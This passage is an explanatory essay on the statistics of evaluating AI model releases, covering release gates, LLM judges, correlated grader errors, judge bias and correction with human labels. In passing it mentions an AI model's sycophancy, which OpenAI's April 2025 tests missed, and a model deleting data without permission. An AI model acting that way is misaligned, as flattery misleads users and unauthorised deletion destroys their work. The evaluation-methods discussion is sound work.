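An expected-cost calculation treats small benefits to many people and severe harm to a few as interchangeable. Suppose an update saves 10 million users 20 cents' worth of time each but destroys $50,000 worth of work for each of ten users. By this calculation the update is worthwhile, since the $2 million benefit exceeds the $500,000 loss, but the ten people who lost their work received almost none of the benefit. A company that counts only its own costs may undervalue the harm further, because the lost work costs it money only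 if users complain, sue or leave.

The calculation is also unreliable when the possible harm is extreme. If a safety failure would cost $5 billion, the stopping rule blocks any release with more than a 0.0004% chance of causing one. A test with a few hundred tasks can't show that the risk is that low. Even a 500-task test would have a 37% chance of missing a fault that appears in one task out of 500. The decision would therefore depend mainly on the $5 billion figure, which is a guess, and a company under pressure to release could choose a smaller number.

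A fixed limit is better for such harms. The company might decide in advance to block any version that deletes data without permission during a test, however much the version would save. Nobody then has to put a price on the lost data, and an impatient manager can't use good scores elsewhere to outweigh the result. But a limit protects users only from harms the company tests for, and OpenAI's tests in April 2025 didn't include one for sycophancy.

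Fixed limits also cause false alarms. If one test result in 1,000 is a spurious failure, a rule that allows no failures in 500 tests will block 39% of sound versions. People therefore need to read the transcript of each failure before counting it.

Cutting the running costs of safety checks is also risky. AISI published results in March 2026 suggesting that modest limits on computing power make models look less capable at security tasks than they are. A cheap test may be good enough for a new line in a prompt, but a test of a new model on the same budget could miss a dangerous ability.

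## Why the number of judgments does not measure an evaluation's value

A team that runs the 500-task gate on 100 changes a year collects 100,000 judgments, because each check marks 500 answers from the current version and 500 from the candidate. Both gates in the yearly cost comparison use that many judgments. Under the comparison's invented costs, the gate that tests the two versions on different tasks is worth $1.31 million a year, or about $13 per judgment, while the one that tests them on the same tasks is worth $3.16 million, or about $32 per judgment.

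### The value of information

The nonprofit Probability Management, in *The Value of Information in War*, credits the Stanford professor Ronald Howard with inventing the theory of information value in 1966. The value of a piece of evidence is the expected gain from making a decision with it instead of without it:

value = expected result of the best decision with the evidence − expected result of the best decision without it

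The standard example is a day with a 10% chance of heavy rain, which would ruin a $500 suit. Going out without an umbrella has an expected loss of $50, so without a forecast it makes sense to buy one for $10. With a perfect forecast, the owner buys one only if it is going to rain, at an average cost of $1, so the forecast is worth $9. If umbrellas cost $600, nobody would buy one to save the suit, and the forecast would be worth nothing. Even with $10 umbrellas, a second perfect forecast would be worth nothing, because the first already settles the decision.

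A judgment at a release gate is useful only if some result would change what the team does. If a manager will release the candidate model regardless of its score, even 1,000 judgments are useless for that decision, though they may help with later repairs.

The $1.31 million and $3.16 million compare each gate with releasing every change unchecked. Howard's stricter definition compares each gate with the best a team could do without one, which under the cost rule is to investigate every change. If the team applied that rule at both gates instead of the 5% test, the weaker gate would be worth about $0.15 million a year more than investigating everything. The paired gate would be worth about $0.8 million more, roughly five times as much for the same number of judgments.

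### Marking the same answer again

The cheapest way to produce more judgments is to have the grader mark the same answers several times. If a team marks n answers K times each, the variance of the average score is

(V_answers + V_grading/K)/n

where V_answers is the variance between answers and V_grading is the variance between repeated marks of one answer. Raising K reduces only the second term.

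In the essay study, *LLM Judges as Raters*, variation between repeated marks made up 7.8% of the total variance, while differences between essays on the same question made up 56.7%. Based on the study's figures, if one judge marks 100 essays once each, the average score has a standard error of about 14.2 points out of 1,000. Marking each essay ten times reduces the error to 13.6 points, while using the same number of judgments to mark 1,000 different essays once each reduces it to 4.5.

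Repeated marking helps more at a paired gate, because testing both versions on the same tasks already removes much of the variation between tasks. In the earlier example of a grader that gives a random 3% of outputs the wrong mark, sensitivity to a 3-point drop was about 50%. Taking the majority of three independent markings would raise it to 67%, and further markings could not raise it above 69%, the gate's sensitivity with a perfect grader. Using the same 3,000 judgments to mark both versions once on 1,500 tasks would raise it to about 89%. But new tasks also need new attempts by both versions, and an attempt at a coding task can cost more than a dollar, so a team with an erratic grader and expensive tasks may do better to mark its saved answers again.

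### Ten graders with the same errors

Using several judge models instead of one seems to avoid this problem, but different models often make the same mistakes. Suppose k graders mark one answer, each with an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two graders have a correlation of ρ. The error variance of their average mark is

σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k

For independent graders it would be σ²/k. The panel is therefore worth only this many independent graders:

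k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With a correlation ρ of 0.6, ten graders are equivalent to 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent graders. Adding more graders raises this number toward a limit of 1/ρ, or about 1.7.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how many independent judges nine models from seven families were worth. The models answered three sets of 1,000 questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, and their majority answer counted as correct. On the first set, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges. Five of them would have been worth almost 2.0. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas we would expect fewer than one such question if their errors were independent.

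| Question set | Majority vote of nine judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% on the first set. Established vote-weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers.

Some of the correlation probably comes from the questions. Kohli deliberately included many that people disagree on, and a judge that sides with a large minority of people counts as wrong. Human annotators' answers were correlated too, though much less. Without trusted labels, a team can't know which judge is best, but a panel still protects against picking a bad one. Kohli cites earlier work in which panels did better than the average single judge.

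Asking one judge several times adds even less information. Yang and colleagues found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by Qwen3 models on the misleading answer pairs in LLMBar, so five votes were worth about 1.05 independent ones. For MiniMax models, the correlation was 0.66 to 0.71. Predicting a jury's accuracy as if its votes were independent typically gave errors of 8 points on LLMBar and 9 on another dataset. Accounting for the correlation cut these errors to less than a point. Juries of different models also did worse than independent voting would predict.

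*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 83 cases in which a decision model called Jev was confidently wrong. The median verdict of three stronger language models was the same wrong answer in 82 of them. Some of the reference labels may be wrong, but another vote from any of these graders would rarely have revealed a real error.

### Errors that never average out

If the graders share a bias b, the expected squared error of a score based on N independent marks is

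b² + σ²/N

More judgments reduce random error but not systematic error. For pass-or-fail judgments, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for a judge's expected pass rate, equivalent to an earlier formula for faulty tests. The expected pass rate depends on the true pass rate and the judge's two error rates, but not on the number of judgments.

Suppose 80% of answers are good, and the judge passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. On average, it will pass 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20%, or 76%, of all answers. With 200 judgments, a typical 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 82% and contains the true rate of 80%. With 20,000, it runs from 75.4% to 76.6% and no longer contains the true rate, because the extra judgments narrow the interval without correcting the judge's errors.

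In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) observed that more judgments did not always make comparisons of machine-translation systems more reliable. The 95% confidence intervals based only on marks from GEMBA, a language-model judge, were very narrow and contained the true difference in human scores only about 30% of the time. In another test, an automatic metric that marked 880 translations from each system was less likely to detect some real differences than people who marked 80.

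The essay study found the same contrast between consistency and accuracy. Nine of the 12 judges met its standard for consistency with one mark per essay, and the other three needed two. But on one set of English essays, the best judge's typical error was 3.54 points, while two trained people typically differed by 1.88 points.

Using one judge for both versions partly protects a release gate from the judge's bias, because a constant bias cancels when the gate subtracts one score from the other. Any bias that differs between the versions remains, as in many of Li's comparisons of coding agents.

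### Tasks that can't separate the versions

The paired test uses only the tasks whose results differ. If the candidate loses L tasks that the current version passed and gains G that it failed, the test statistic is approximately

(L − G)/√(L + G)

Adding tasks doesn't necessarily improve a gate's chance of detecting a regression. If a team expands the 500-task gate with 500 tasks that both versions always pass, the gate makes 2,000 judgments per change instead of 1,000. A candidate with a net loss of 15 tasks still has the same net loss, and the gate still has a 69% chance of detecting it. The reported drop shrinks from 3 points to 1.5, which makes the regression look milder. Adding tasks that both versions always fail has the same effect.

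A task that every version so far has passed may still belong in a regression suite, because its value depends on the chance that a future version will fail it. If a change stops an agent from logging in, one login task will reveal the fault, and adding near copies of that task would produce 50 more judgments without revealing anything else.

### Correcting cheap scores with a few trusted ones

Many teams can't afford enough human marks and don't want to rely on a biased judge. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing programs either treat the judge's output as the truth or apply rough corrections such as combining several prompts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a more reliable approach. The judge marks a large number of answers, people mark a small random sample, and the sample shows how far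 the judge is off:

estimate = judge's average on N answers + average of (human mark − judge's mark) on n other answers

For example, a judge marks 10,000 answers and passes 84%. On 400 other answers from the same source, the judge passes 85% and people pass 80%, so the judge is 5 points too lenient. Subtracting those 5 points from 84% gives a corrected estimate of 79%. The method requires no assumption about how the judge works, but the human-marked answers have to be a random sample of the answers the team wants to measure.

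The variance of the estimate is

Var(judge's mark)/N + Var(human mark − judge's mark)/n

If the judge and the people disagree on 9% of the 400 answers, the standard error is 1.52 points. The 400 human marks alone would give a standard error of 2.0 points, so adding the judge makes them as useful as about 690 human marks. Having the judge mark a million answers instead of 10,000 would reduce the standard error only to 1.48 points, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 human marks. Doubling the human marks to 800 would reduce it to about 1.1 points.

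As a refinement, the team can multiply the judge's marks by a weight. With the best weight, the result is never less precise than human marks alone, since a useless judge gets a weight of zero. In practice, the team has to estimate the best weight from the human-marked sample.

To compare two versions, the team replaces each mark with the difference between the two versions' marks on the same task. Gao, Sicilia and Shi show that when the judge has marked far more tasks than people have, the share of human marks saved is about r², where r is the correlation between the human differences and the judge's. The team therefore saves a quarter of the human marks at a correlation of 0.5 and about half at 0.7.

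On six datasets from an annual translation competition, the corrected intervals were narrower than those from human marks alone, and their coverage stayed close to 95%. Testing the systems on different texts instead of the same ones increased the variance of the corrected estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset, so pairing still matters after the correction. With few human marks, the usual test based on a normal curve could raise too many false alarms. A permutation test, which compares the result with results from randomly swapping the two systems, was more reliable.

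The saving can be small for coding agents. An interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so the 5% narrowing in Li's comparisons reduces the number of reference marks needed by only about 10%.

### A limit on the labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on what any such correction can achieve. Suppose the evaluated model truly passes a share b of tasks, and the judge's mark matches the true mark on a share a. Both marks are pass or fail. The team has true labels for n randomly chosen answers and can have the judge mark as many others as it likes. If

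0.5 ≤ a ≤ b

then no unbiased method can be more precise than 2n true labels would be without the judge. A judge that is no better at judging than the model is at the task can therefore save at most half of the true labels, however many judgments it makes.

The proof has two steps. The researchers first show that using the judge can multiply the effective number of labels by at most

1/(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is here the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. They then show that ρ² can't exceed one half when a is no greater than b.

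Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 tasks correctly, and a judge grades 90 of those 100 answers correctly. Even if the judge catches all five wrong answers, it must also have marked ten correct answers wrong, so only 5 of the 15 failures it reports are real.

The limit is often lower than two. If the model's pass rate and the judge's agreement are both 80%, the best possible factor is 1.6. If the judge is also equally accurate on good and bad answers, the factor is 1.36, so 400 labels give about as much precision as 544 would without the judge. A judge can also have high agreement and provide no information. When a model passes 95% of tasks, a judge that passes everything agrees with the true marks 95% of the time.

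In experiments on the knowledge test MMLU and the chat benchmark MT-Bench, the gain with pass-or-fail marks stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Dorner and colleagues also tried replacing these marks with the probability that a judge assigned to an answer. This increased the gain, but not above two for the strongest models.

The theorem doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit rises to a factor of four. A company whose product runs on a small, cheap model can therefore benefit greatly from a strong judge. The theorem is more likely to apply to a developer testing its newest model, since the best available judge may be no better than that model. Choosing which answers to label by category can also help, though in the researchers' tests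 on strong models it rarely raised the gain above a factor of two. The limit applies equally to poorly instructed human markers.

### When more judgments do help

Throughput, the number of judgments per hour or per dollar, matters most when the failure is rare. If a failure occurs in a share q of uses, the probability of seeing it at least once in N independent uses is 1 − (1 − q)^N. For a 95% chance of seeing it,

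N = ln 0.05/ln(1 − q), or approximately 3/q

A failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 samples to detect. At two minutes each, people would need 1,000 hours to check them. At the prices in *Who Drifted*, the strong judge would cost about $47 and the cheap one about $6. A live product already produces the answers to be checked. The failure has only a 5% chance of occurring in a 500-task gate, however good the grader is.

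People can check what the judge flags, so it doesn't have to be accurate enough to settle each case. If it detects 80% of real failures, the team needs about 37,500 samples instead of 30,000. If it also wrongly flags one sound answer in 1,000, people have to read about 40 answers, three of them real failures, and that rises to nearly 380 answers if it wrongly flags one in 100. The samples must also be different uses of the product. Running the same 500 tasks 60 times produces 30,000 judgments but won't reveal a fault that those tasks never trigger.

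Cheap judgments can also cover more topics, languages and kinds of user, but this helps only if the team analyses these groups separately. The pooled monitor in *Who Drifted* missed the decline in one topic even when the strong judge marked three times as many answers.

Choosing judgments well can also cost less than paying for a better judge. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) used a Llama model to find the best items in a set by comparing them in pairs. With 120 comparisons, the basic method found 50% of the top items. Correcting the judge's bias raised this to 61%, and also choosing the most informative comparisons raised it to 82%. The corrected Llama judge cost less than a frontier model for the same level of success, though the frontier model could find every top item for about 42 cents.

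### What to report beside throughput

A program can report its throughput together with measures that are closer to its value.

| Measure | What to state |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The probability of detecting a decline of a stated size, and the false alarm rate |
| Agreement with trusted labels | Agreement on recent outputs from both versions, corrected for chance |
| Time to detection | The typical delay before an alarm, and the share of declines that never cause one |
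| Decisions changed | How many releases the evidence stopped or allowed, and how many of those decisions proved right |

For the paired gate, the first entry would be 69% for a 3-point drop, with false alarms for 5% of unchanged versions.

Agreement needs correcting for chance because two graders that pass most answers will often agree by accident. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e). Here p_o is the share of answers on which the graders actually agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by accident. If both graders pass 90% of answers, they will agree on 82% by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found that kappa on MT-Bench was 33 to 41 points lower than raw agreement. For a program that combines judge and human marks, r² is more useful still, because it directly gives the share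 of human marks that using the judge can save.

Judging more answers a day can save money because it shortens the time to detect a regression, which does more harm the longer it stays in use. In *Who Drifted*, when the strong judge marked every answer, it took a median of 327 answers to detect a decline in one topic, or about eight hours at 1,000 answers a day and 47 minutes at 10,000. When the strong judge marked only 30% of answers, the monitor missed 28% of the declines. A median delay calculated only from the detected declines would therefore make this cheaper arrangement look better than it is.

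To count the decisions an evaluation changed, the team has to write down what it would do with each change before it sees the score. If it would otherwise have released all 100 changes in the yearly example, the paired gate reversed about 11 decisions, 7 of them correctly, and the gate with different tasks reversed about 8, 3 of them correctly. A gate that guards against a rare disaster may be worth running even if it goes years without changing a decision, so the team has to use planted faults to find out whether it would work.
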